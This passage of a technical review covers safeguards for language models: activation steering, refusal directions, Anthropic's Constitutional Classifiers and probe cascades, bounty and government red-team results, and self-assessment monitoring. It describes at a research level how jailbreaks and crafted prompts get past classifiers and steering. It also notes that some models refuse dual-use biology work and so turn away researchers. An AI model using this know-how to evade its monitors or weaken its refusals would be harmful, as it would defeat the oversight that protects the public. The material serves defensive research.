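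The adapters add less computation than the inspectors and rewriters. This estimate assumes a 100-token question, a 200-token answer and a rewriter with seven billion weights. The core model processes 300 tokens. The rewriter reads those 300 and writes another 200, so each rewrite adds about 167% to the computation for that answer. If the inspectors call one rewriter for every tenth answer (also an assumption), rewriting adds 17% on average, and running three inspectors adds about 5%. Three classifying adapters add about 2%.

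The larger the core model, the smaller the rewriter's share of the total computation. With a core model of 70 billion weights, the same rewrite adds only about 17% to the computation needed for the original answer, while an adapter with the same design would grow with the core model. The delay is harder to avoid, because a rewriter that corrects whole answers cannot start until the core model has finished, and the user sees nothing until then.

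## Activation steering: how well it controls current models

Activation steering changes the core model's activations while the model is writing its answer, whereas a rewriter has to wait until the answer is finished. A developer computes a list of numbers, called a steering vector, and adds it to the activations whenever the model runs. This takes very little extra computation, but it requires access to the running network, so most published tests use small open models.

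### Adding a direction to the activations

To make a steering vector, a developer runs the model on pairs of texts that differ in one attribute and as little else as possible, and records the activations h in one layer. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use a common recipe in which both texts are the same multiple-choice question followed by different answers. The vector is the average difference:

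v = average of (h with the attribute − h without it)

While the model writes, the software replaces h with

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the guidance strength, and a negative value pushes the output away from the attribute. PPLM computes a new gradient for every token, whereas v is the same for all tokens and prompts.

In a made-up example, an activation consists of only two numbers. The first rises as a reply becomes more cheerful, and the second rises as the model becomes more likely to refuse. The cheerful examples average (5, 1) and the gloomy ones average (1, 3). The second number is lower for the cheerful examples because those replies also happen to be more compliant. The steering vector is the cheerful average minus the gloomy one, or (4, −2).

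A user now makes a harmful request, which produces the activation (2, 3.5). This model refuses whenever the second number is above 3, so without steering it would refuse. With α = 0.5, the result is

h′ = (2, 3.5) + 0.5 · (4, −2) = (4, 2.5)

The reply becomes more cheerful, as the developer wanted, but the second number has dropped below 3, so the model answers the harmful request. If the developer had first removed the refusal part of the vector, leaving (4, 0), the activation would be (4, 3.5) and the model would still refuse, in a cheerful tone.

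Real activations contain thousands of numbers, none of which represents refusal on its own. Researchers measure how closely two directions align by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. In the example, the cheerful vector and the refusal direction have a cosine similarity of −0.45.

### A small network that sets the strength

A developer can also steer a model towards refusal. If the steering strength α is the same for every request, a high value makes the model refuse harmless requests and a low value lets harmful ones through. Conditional methods adjust the steering to each request. CAST, an early example, applies the refusal vector only if the model's activations suggest that the request is harmful. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns to steer in a way that leaves the activations of harmless prompts nearly unchanged, and *ALTSTEER*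 (2026) also steers the reply towards a constructive alternative after the refusal.

Hegazy, Elhoushi and Alanwar (2025), in *Guiding Giants*, train a small network to set the strength. Their refusal direction d comes from the core model's numerical representations of words. They take the average for phrases such as "I cannot", subtract the average for phrases such as "Certainly", and scale the result to length 1. The controller reads the activations at the end of the user's prompt, from the last third of the layers. It produces a strength s and a weight w between 0 and 1 for each layer, and the software then adds

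s · w · α · d

to that layer's activations at every token of the reply. Hegazy and colleagues trained the controller to output s = 1 for harmful prompts and s = 0 for harmless ones. With s = 1, w = 0.5 and their setting of α = 2, each layer receives a push of length 1.

The table shows the percentage of prompts that each system refused. ToxicChat contains toxic messages to chatbots, the jailbreaks come from the web, and AdvBench contains plain harmful requests.

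| Core model | Controller | ToxicChat | Jailbreaks | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 32.0% | 12.2% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST | 46.0% | 63.9% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Guiding Giants | 93.0% | 78.9% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 27.0% | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| Mistral-7B | CAST | 43.3% | 64.3% | 91.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Guiding Giants | 95.0% | 81.7% | 98.2% |

These gains are large, but the way refusals were counted favours the method. The main test was whether the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, which Hegazy and colleagues also used to build the steering vector. The list includes "I don't", which also appears in many replies that are not refusals. GPT-4o served only as a second check.

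The side effects were small on Llama-3.1-8B. On ordinary requests, a judge preferred the steered replies 49.8% of the time, effectively a tie, and the MMLU score fell from 63.0 to 60.8. On Mistral-7B, MMLU fell from 57.1 to 54.2 and a test of commonsense reasoning fell from 69.8 to 65.4. The paper does not report how often the steered models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, which are the requests a controller like this is most likely to get wrong.

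Hegazy and colleagues also varied α on Llama-3.1-8B:

| α | Refused, ToxicChat | Refused, jailbreaks | Preferred to unsteered replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.2% | 28.4% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 68.7% | 52.1% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 81.0% | 45.2% |
| 4 | 95.1% | 81.5% | 42.1% |

Raising α above 2 barely increases refusals and makes ordinary replies worse. Nearly a fifth of the jailbreaks still work at the strongest setting, presumably because the controller classifies those prompts as harmless and sets s close to zero. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cause this deliberately by writing a harmful prompt whose activations resemble those of a harmless one.

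The contribution of the layer weights is less clear. Setting them all to 0.5 lowered refusals on ToxicChat from 93.0% to 71.8%, and the paper concludes that the controller learned which layers matter. But the training objective contains only s, so nothing directly trains the part of the network that outputs the weights. The weights averaged 0.509, about what an untrained network would produce.

### RealControlBench

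Papers that introduce a steering method usually test it on a few attributes that its inventors chose. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) instead compares six existing methods with plain prompting on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The methods differ mostly in how they find the direction. CAA takes the average difference described above, PCA and LAT use the direction along which the examples vary most, and a fourth method uses the weights of a linear probe. ITI shifts only selected parts of a layer. The sixth method, which uses a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into more interpretable parts), ran only on Gemma.

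The benchmark has five domains:

- **Instruction following.** The model sees only a question, and steering has to impose a rule, such as writing in lowercase or using no commas.
- **Tool use.** The model has to call the right software tool, ask for missing information, or recognise that no tool fits. Some tests continue over several turns.
- **Reasoning.** Steering should raise accuracy on mathematics problems.
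- **Reasoning length.** Steering should shorten the working without making the answer wrong.
- **Safety awareness.** The model sees a command that an AI agent is about to run, along with everything the agent has done so far, and has to label the command safe or unsafe.

Each cell below shows the score without control, then with prompting, then with whichever steering method did best. Picking the best method after seeing the results makes steering look better than it would in practice, since a developer would have to choose a method in advance.

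| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 3.2 / 95.6 / 39.3 | 0.5 / 90.9 / 28.0 | 0.5 / 89.9 / 34.0 |
| Tool use, first decision | 32.0 / 40.5 / 42.0 | 25.7 / 41.0 / 29.2 | 38.7 / 65.7 / 46.3 |
| Tool use, after follow-up | 13.0 / 24.5 / 18.3 | 2.0 / 20.8 / 4.0 | 20.5 / 45.3 / 26.5 |
| Tool use, several turns | 8.3 / 9.5 / 10.5 | 3.0 / 4.7 / 7.0 | 0.5 / 1.0 / 1.2 |
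| Mathematics (MATH500) | 81.4 / 79.3 / 84.3 | 48.6 / 52.1 / 51.8 | 50.4 / 47.9 / 51.1 |
| Safety awareness | 37.2 / 46.9 / 48.3 | 34.7 / 51.1 / 46.1 | 33.8 / 48.9 / 51.1 |

Prompting is much better than steering at getting models to follow instructions. For example, every steering method scored 0% with every model on the instruction to end each reply with "Hope this helps!" A likely reason is that adding the same vector at every token can change the style of a whole reply but gives the model no information about when the reply is about to end.

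No steering method was best on every measure. The linear probe's direction was best or joint best among the steering methods on MATH500 for all three models, but it hardly changed safety awareness. LAT was best on safety awareness for Qwen3 and Gemma-2. PCA gave the best first decisions about tools on Qwen3, but its success rate after the follow-up was only 16.3%, compared with 24.5% for prompting.

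Gains on one set of problems did not reliably carry over to another. On Qwen3, all five methods improved MATH500 and none improved a second set, AMC 2023. On Llama, LAT raised AMC 2023 from 25% to 35% but lowered a third set, AIME 2024, from 6.7% to 3.3%. (Those last two sets are tiny, and the fall on AIME amounts to one problem.)

The cost in accuracy is clearest for reasoning length on Llama:

| Control | Change in length | Correct answers |
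|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.6% |
| Prompting | −29.6% | 47.2% |
| PCA | −3.0% | 49.0% |
| CAA | −19.3% | 30.6% |
| LAT | −20.0% | 30.6% |
| Linear probe | −22.8% | 33.8% |

The three methods that substantially shortened the working also lost a third or more of the correct answers. On the other two models, steering shortened the working by at most 3.2%, while prompting shortened it by about 40% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 and 4.6 points.

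The safety gains are less useful than they look, because steering reduced false alarms but did not help any of the models catch more dangerous commands. This is an estimate based on the accuracy and F1 scores that Cai and colleagues report, and it assumes that the models rarely gave invalid answers. On Qwen3, correctly flagged unsafe commands made up about 35% of the test set with no control, with prompting and with LAT. The share of safe commands correctly labelled safe rose from about 2% of the test set to 12% with prompting and 13% with LAT. Gemma-2 shows the same pattern, and on Llama the best methods flagged slightly fewer unsafe commands than with no control. The test also measures only whether a model recognises danger, not whether it would decline to run the command.

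RealControlBench is good evidence against relying on a fixed steering vector, at least in models of this size. It did not test conditional methods such as *Guiding Giants*. The success of prompting doesn't support using a separate controller either, because prompting leaves the control inside the core model.

### Limiting the side effects

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents MISVO, a method that limits how far steering may change the model's predictions. MISVO adds a separate vector at each position of the reply, just before the final calculation that produces the logits. It computes new vectors for every prompt. On the smaller models, the core model writes 16 replies, a reward model scores them, and the software adjusts the vectors to make high-scoring replies more likely. After 16 rounds, it returns the best of the 256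 replies.

A simple way to restrain the vectors would be to penalise their length. But two vectors of equal length can have very different effects, and one that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect at all. MISVO's penalty instead approximates the KL divergence between the steered and original next-token distributions:

KL ≈ ½ · (variance of the changes in the logits)

The variance weights each token by its original probability. If a token's logit rises by 1, the penalty is 0.125 if the token had a 50% chance, but only 0.005 if it had a 1% chance.

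Entesari and colleagues measured the change on 100 prompts, using a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The divergence in the table is the sum over all tokens of a reply.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 256 unsteered replies | 8.89 | – |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Steering with a penalty on length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| AISP, an earlier steering method | 9.28 | 303.9 |
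| MISVO | 9.60 | 47.5 |

The penalty cut the change in the model's predictions by about 70% without lowering the reward. Across seven combinations of model and task, covering general questions and programming, MISVO had the highest average reward in five and tied for the highest in one. With the smallest model, MISVO's programs passed 73.9% of the tests, compared with 70.3% when choosing the best of the same number of unsteered replies.

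The approximation is accurate only when steering changes the logits slightly. If steering raises the logit of a 1% token by 5, the token's probability rises to 60% and the true divergence is about 2.1, but the formula gives 0.12. The penalty can therefore be too small to prevent strong steering towards an unlikely token. On the general questions, the same reward model guided the steering and graded the results. MISVO took 49 seconds per prompt and 10.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with 24 seconds and 3.7 gigabytes for drawing 256 unsteered replies. Entesari and colleagues did not test its effect on refusals.

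*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski et al., 2026) attributes some of the damage to the choice of direction. The direction is usually derived from finished texts, so it represents behaviour the text already shows. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and during that working its eventual behaviour may still be undetermined. In one case, a model complied with a request 70% of the time when its working began with "Okay, so I need to", compared with 40% when it began with "Alright, so I need to".

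Kortukov and colleagues interrupted replies after each sentence, had the model finish each fragment ten times, and trained a linear probe to predict how often a behaviour would follow. The probe identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time. Probes trained only on final answers did significantly worse. To steer the model, the software has it write several versions of the next sentence and keeps the one that the probe rates best. The method is similar to reweighting tokens with a value function, but it works on whole sentences. It left the quality of the text almost unchanged, and on gpt-oss-20b it worked for two behaviours that ordinary steering could not control. The drawback is that the model has to write every sentence several times.

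### Steering several attributes at once

In practice, steering vectors interfere with each other, so a developer can't simply keep one for each attribute and add up whichever ones a customer wants. Developers often average vectors to keep the total push moderate. Averaging the cheerful vector (4, −2) from the earlier example with (0, 4), a vector that strengthens refusal, gives (2, 1). The push towards cheerfulness halves, but the push towards refusal drops from 4 to 1, because the cheerful vector also works against refusal.

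*Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier remedies. MAT-Steer trains the vectors to be perpendicular to each other and adjusts the strength of each one at every token. CONFST selects the examples that express an attribute most clearly before averaging them. Both methods still assume that the effects of separate vectors add together.

Oozeer and colleagues drop that assumption. They train one classifier to recognise all the attributes from the core model's activations, then follow its gradient towards the chosen combination, much as PPLM does with a single attribute. The steering direction therefore depends on both the text and the chosen combination. They tested six conversational tones and ten debating styles on three models with three to seven billion weights, steering towards one, two or three attributes at a time. Their method beat averaged CAA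 vectors in every comparison, as measured by a second classifier applied to the final layer's activations.

Readers may not notice the differences. A language model's judgements of the texts favoured the same method as the second classifier in 10 of the 15 combinations where that classifier measured the largest differences. Coin flips would agree at least that often about 15% of the time. None of the attributes concerned safety, so the experiments do not show whether a developer could add a tone without weakening refusals.

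### When harmless steering weakens refusals

Real models show the same side effect as the invented example in which a cheerful vector suppressed a refusal. Li and colleagues steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, towards traits that have no obvious connection with refusing requests. Some vectors made the models easier to jailbreak and others made them harder. A vector's cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction predicted this effect much better than the trait's meaning, which was a poor guide, and explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that overlapped with the refusal direction, the effect on refusals shrank.

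In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found that two vectors a developer might well want to use also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, although both were built entirely from harmless examples. One discouraged needless refusals and lowered the share of harmless requests that Gemma-7B refused from 18% to 1%. The other encouraged JSON, a format that other software can read, and raised the share of valid outputs from Llama-2-7B from 61% to 74%. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increase in harmful compliance mainly to the first few words of the reply. Refusals usually begin in a recognisable way, and a vector that favours a different opening makes a refusal less likely to start.

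Users can exploit the weakness without access to the steering vector, because it affects every request to the steered model. Xiong and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so retraining the model instead would not necessarily avoid the problem. But a developer who adds a steering vector for tone or format has to repeat the safety tests on the combined system, and doing so for every combination of vectors would use up much of the saving expected from separate controllers.

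## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: external safeguards in production

A steering vector can change how readily a model refuses. A classifier that only blocks text avoids this side effect because it doesn't alter the replies it lets through. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used such classifiers on some of its models since May 2025. They are mainly meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude's alignment training already makes it refuse these requests, so the classifiers matter most when a jailbreak gets past that training.

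*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and beginners cannot tell which answers are wrong, so a single answer helps them much less than a jailbreak that keeps working.

### From written rules to trained classifiers

Anthropic's researchers build the classifiers in four steps:

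1. They write a "constitution", a list in plain English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, while purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A version of Claude with no training to refuse writes questions in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers.
3. Language models paraphrase and translate these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and invent new attacks.
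4. The researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless text and fine-tune two language models on the result.

The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the reply as the core model writes it. At every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful, and the software stops the reply once this estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore still watch an answer appear word by word.

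Stopping a reply is irreversible, and the classifier's training takes this into account. By the later stages of training, the classifier's prediction at each token is its highest estimate of harm so far in the reply. A confident mistake early in a harmless reply is then penalised at every later token too, so training strongly discourages such mistakes.

To change the policy, Anthropic rewrites the constitution, generates new examples and trains new classifiers, but leaves the core model unchanged. Sharma and colleagues did this between tests, replacing rules on all four types of weapon with rules on chemical weapons only. Anthropic also warns that the cybersecurity classifiers on its newer Fable model may change in response to feedback.

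These controllers are far bigger than the single-layer classifiers that steered GPT-2 away from insults. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the first ones from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and later ones from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks. This fits the earlier worry that recognising dangerous chemistry requires a model that knows chemistry.

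OpenAI has tried to avoid the retraining step. Its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two classifiers with public weights that read the policy together with the text, reason step by step, and give a verdict. A developer changes the rules by editing the policy, without generating any data.

OpenAI acknowledges that this flexible approach can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model judged a text under several policies at once and had to get every verdict right. The 120b model did so 46.3% of the time, the 20b model 43.6%, and OpenAI's internal version 52.2%. Reasoning is also slow, and in some launches safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute. The company first runs small, fast classifiers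 to choose which text the reasoning model should check.

Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own models and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as a classifier, was less robust to jailbreaks than the trained classifiers, refused more ordinary requests and used more compute.

### How the 2025 system held up

Anthropic tested the design in three ways, on more than one version of it.

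| Test | System | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bug bounty | Prototype covering all four weapon types | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours, ten questions | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test | Improved version for chemical weapons | 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Public demo | Chemical-weapons questions | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours, eight questions | One universal jailbreak |

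In the invited bounty, participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting the guarded model to answer all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of the 113 reports contained qualifying answers to all ten. Under a stricter standard, which required about the same detail as an unprotected model would give, the best participant got the model to answer six.

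However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. That rate is too high for a commercial chatbot, and blocking so much makes jailbreaks harder to find. One participant appeared to succeed, but only because a software error released up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

Sharma and colleagues use the bounty to estimate how much a partly successful attacker would gain. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative. Its weakness is the assumption of independence, because a jailbreak that works on one question is likely to work on similar ones, and a universal jailbreak works on nearly all of them.

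The automated test used classifiers fine-tuned from Haiku. They cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that had beaten Claude's alignment training. The prototype's two classifiers stopped a similar share of the successful prompts that people wrote for the bounty, cutting the success rate from 14% with alignment training alone to 0.5%. The bounty rate started much lower because participants had disguised their questions so heavily that even a model with no safety training gave useful detail only 16% of the time.

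Even at an average success rate of 4.4%, an attacker who tried fifty unrelated prompts, each with that chance of working, would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the improved version used 23.7% more compute than the unguarded model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations. The rise was not statistically significant, so the true increase could be zero or twice as large.

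Anthropic then opened a demo to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough. The 339 participants in the table are those who passed at least one question. No one passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

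The demo made attacks easier in two ways. Participants had a grader, whereas a real attacker would have to test a recipe by following it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in production it could watch for users who repeatedly trigger them and train the classifiers against any attacks those users find.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

Judging inputs and outputs separately was a weakness because a reply's meaning can depend on the request, so a request and its reply can each look harmless alone but be harmful together.

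*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the request and then the reply as the core model writes it. It needed no special training, because Anthropic's standard input classifier also worked well when given both the request and the reply.

The researchers ran bounties on four successive systems, each with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight. In the table, compute is relative to the older design with separate classifiers. Refusals are measured on real traffic.

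| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | Compute for classifiers | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 730 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 360 |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 500 |

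The exchange classifier cut the rate of successful attacks by more than half, but there were very few successes to compare. If every attempt had the same chance of success against both systems, a drop at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time. For the probe system compared with the separate classifiers, the figure is about 15%. The four systems also guarded three different Claude models, and Anthropic replaced four of the questions and changed the rewards before the last two bounties. The steady decline in the table is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that each system is harder to break than the one before.

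Finding a universal jailbreak also took longer against the exchange classifier. Participants found four against the separate classifiers and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found only one against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks of the kind that worked on the older system, using questions from GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Someone trying to make a weapon would get more wrong answers and could not easily spot them. The large gap between the two scores under attack worries the researchers because it suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces accuracy less.

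The exchange classifier's 50% increase in compute is relative to the older classifiers, not the core model. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, the exchange classifier would add about 36%, not 74%.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Most requests have nothing to do with weapons, so running a capable classifier on all of them wastes compute. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more capable classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because each one only triggers a second check that the user never notices.

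Cunningham and colleagues used a first-stage model that cost about a third as much as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore saves about 57%. The first stage accounts for 77% of what remains, because it still has to read every exchange.

The reported saving is larger, a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. That figure includes a newer second-stage model and more efficient software, which together made the second stage three times cheaper by itself. (Multiplying the two savings gives 6.9, so this simple sum probably leaves out some costs.)

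The weakness of a cascade is that the second classifier can't catch an attack the first one misses. If the first classifier flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system stops about 93%, and no improvement to the second classifier could raise that above 98%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests.

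### A probe as the first stage

To save more compute, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a linear probe, a logistic regression on the activations that every layer of the core model already computes at the current token. In their example, which uses the open model Gemma 3 27B, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

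The probe must score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Value functions have the same problem. If a harmless exchange and a harmful one begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the score for those words towards 50%. Such a score would suit a controller that forecasts whether a reply will become harmful, but in one that stops replies it would cause false alarms, because the shared words are harmless.

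To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's logits over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word cannot trigger it. They also weight each position in the training loss by e^z, where z is the averaged logit. If three positions have averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange with almost no penalty, while one confident false alarm in a harmless exchange dominates the loss.

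About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by people succeeded against the probe. It beat the first-stage classifier and nearly matched the second-stage one, which needs much more compute, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the second-stage classifier worked better than using either alone. The scores of these two were less correlated than those of two classifiers that read text, so they tended to miss different attacks.

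In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The software then averages the two logits:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, if the probe estimates an 88% chance of harm (a logit of 2) and the classifier estimates 5% (a logit of −3), the average logit is −0.25, which is a 44% chance of harm.

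Since the probe uses almost no compute, the whole system uses about 0.055 on the scale above, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This 7.9-fold reduction agrees with the eightfold reduction the researchers report. Removing the old first stage cuts compute by a factor of 4.3, and sending fewer exchanges to the second stage cuts it by the remaining factor of 1.8.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to compute on traffic to Claude Opus 4. The percentage depends on the core model, because the same classifier adds proportionally more to a model that uses less compute. The paper's headline fortyfold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four.

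### How much separation the probe gives up

Most of the final reduction in compute came from reading the core model's activations. The system is still an external controller, but it is less independent than the 2025 classifiers, which needed only text. Like Apple's adapters, the probe works with only one core model, so Anthropic has to train a new one for each model, and an outside company could not build one for Claude.

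Comparing the two cascades gives a rough estimate of the extra compute that full separation requires. The text-only cascade used 27.8% as much compute as the separate classifiers, and the probe cascade used 3.5%. If the separate classifiers added 23.7% to the core model's compute, the text-only cascade would add 6.6% and the probe cascade 0.8%. Keeping the controller entirely outside the core model would then add about six percentage points more than using the probe cascade. A developer who often replaces core models, or who guards models from several companies, might reasonably accept that.

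Anthropic argues that the probe also adds security, because an attacker can manipulate Claude's final output more easily than its internal representations. Bounty participants found one vulnerability, but they attacked the complete system, so the result does not show whether the probe adds security. The design relies heavily on Anthropic's claim, because the second classifier does not check attacks that the probe misses.

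### Counting the refusals

Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals by running the final system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original system, whose rate was 0.38%.

The two figures come from very different measurements. The 0.38% was a statistically insignificant increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%. Compared with that rate, the new system reduced refusals by about 32%. The exchange classifier and the text-only cascade both refused fewer requests than the probe system.

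Some of the 500 refusals must also be correct, since people ask Claude for help with weapons. Fewer than 500 are therefore false, but the published rate does not show how many.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused more often. A request for a cake recipe is very unlikely to trigger a classifier for biological weapons, but a virologist's question may. If, hypothetically, one request in a hundred concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell on those, the refusal rate for that group would be 500 in 10,000, or 5%. Sharma and colleagues found that the 2025 classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions.

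Even experts find it hard to separate legitimate biology research from dangerous work, because vaccine research often uses the same methods as work on making a virus more dangerous. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and Anthropic's other recent models reject such dual-use requests entirely. This blocks more misuse but also turns away legitimate researchers.

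### What outside testers found

Anthropic designed the classifiers, chose the questions and graded the answers in all these tests. The final system faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks in its bounty, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In the bounty on the text-only cascade, nobody found one jailbreak that drew out answers to every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But the paper reports that experts working outside that bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. When nobody finds a universal jailbreak in a bounty, it may therefore mean only that the participants lacked the skill, tools or time.

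Stronger evidence came in February 2026, when the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported using an automated attack to find universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier that OpenAI uses for GPT-5. The jailbreaks worked on questions about biological misuse that UK AISI had not used to develop the attack.

Government testers have also helped to improve the system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the two agencies tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. UK AISI found a way around every company's system that it tested, as Computer Weekly reported, but the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across successive models. Realistically, these classifiers help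 by making attacks take more time and effort, which gives the developer time to notice them.

A controller protects only the models it is attached to, so a user who is refused can try a less restricted model. According to Leong, in May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifiers flagged a request to draft a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The user was affiliated with a military research institute. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from.

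The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), reports that the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. None of the robustness figures apply to those conversations, although Claude's alignment training was still in place.

### Monitoring after the reply

Anthropic uses other safeguards alongside blocking. From the first deployment in 2025, it planned to run more powerful classifiers after the conversation to look for jailbreaks that the real-time ones had missed. It has since listed access controls, bug bounties, threat intelligence and rapid response among its other measures.

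In June 2026 Anthropic added a method that uses no separate classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how the software adds a short instruction after each reply, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether it refused the request. This takes little compute because Claude has already processed the conversation and writes only a few extra tokens.

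On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classed as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These rates are measured against another model's classifications, so harmful conversations that both missed don't count as errors. The false-positive rate was 1%, or 10,000 in every million harmless conversations. That would be far too high for blocking, given that the real-time system refuses about 500 requests per million. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment only flags conversations for review, and the real-time classifiers still do the blocking.

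Self-assessment improves automatically as the core model gets more capable, and Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But it lacks the independence of a separate controller. A jailbreak that misleads Claude while it writes a reply may also mislead it when it assesses the conversation, and any change to Claude's weights also changes the monitor.

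If someone divides a harmful project among many innocent-looking requests, neither a model assessing a single conversation nor an exchange classifier can easily detect it. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of a monitoring system for businesses that looks for patterns across requests. The system sends suspicious cases to the customer's own security team because Anthropic cannot see the underlying conversations.

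## One trained model released with different safeguards

Anthropic's classifiers run separately from the model, so the company can decide for each group of customers whether to use them. On 9 June 2026 it released one trained model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone and has classifiers that cover hacking, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 runs without some of those classifiers, and only a small group of vetted organisations can use it. OpenAI made a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra in September.

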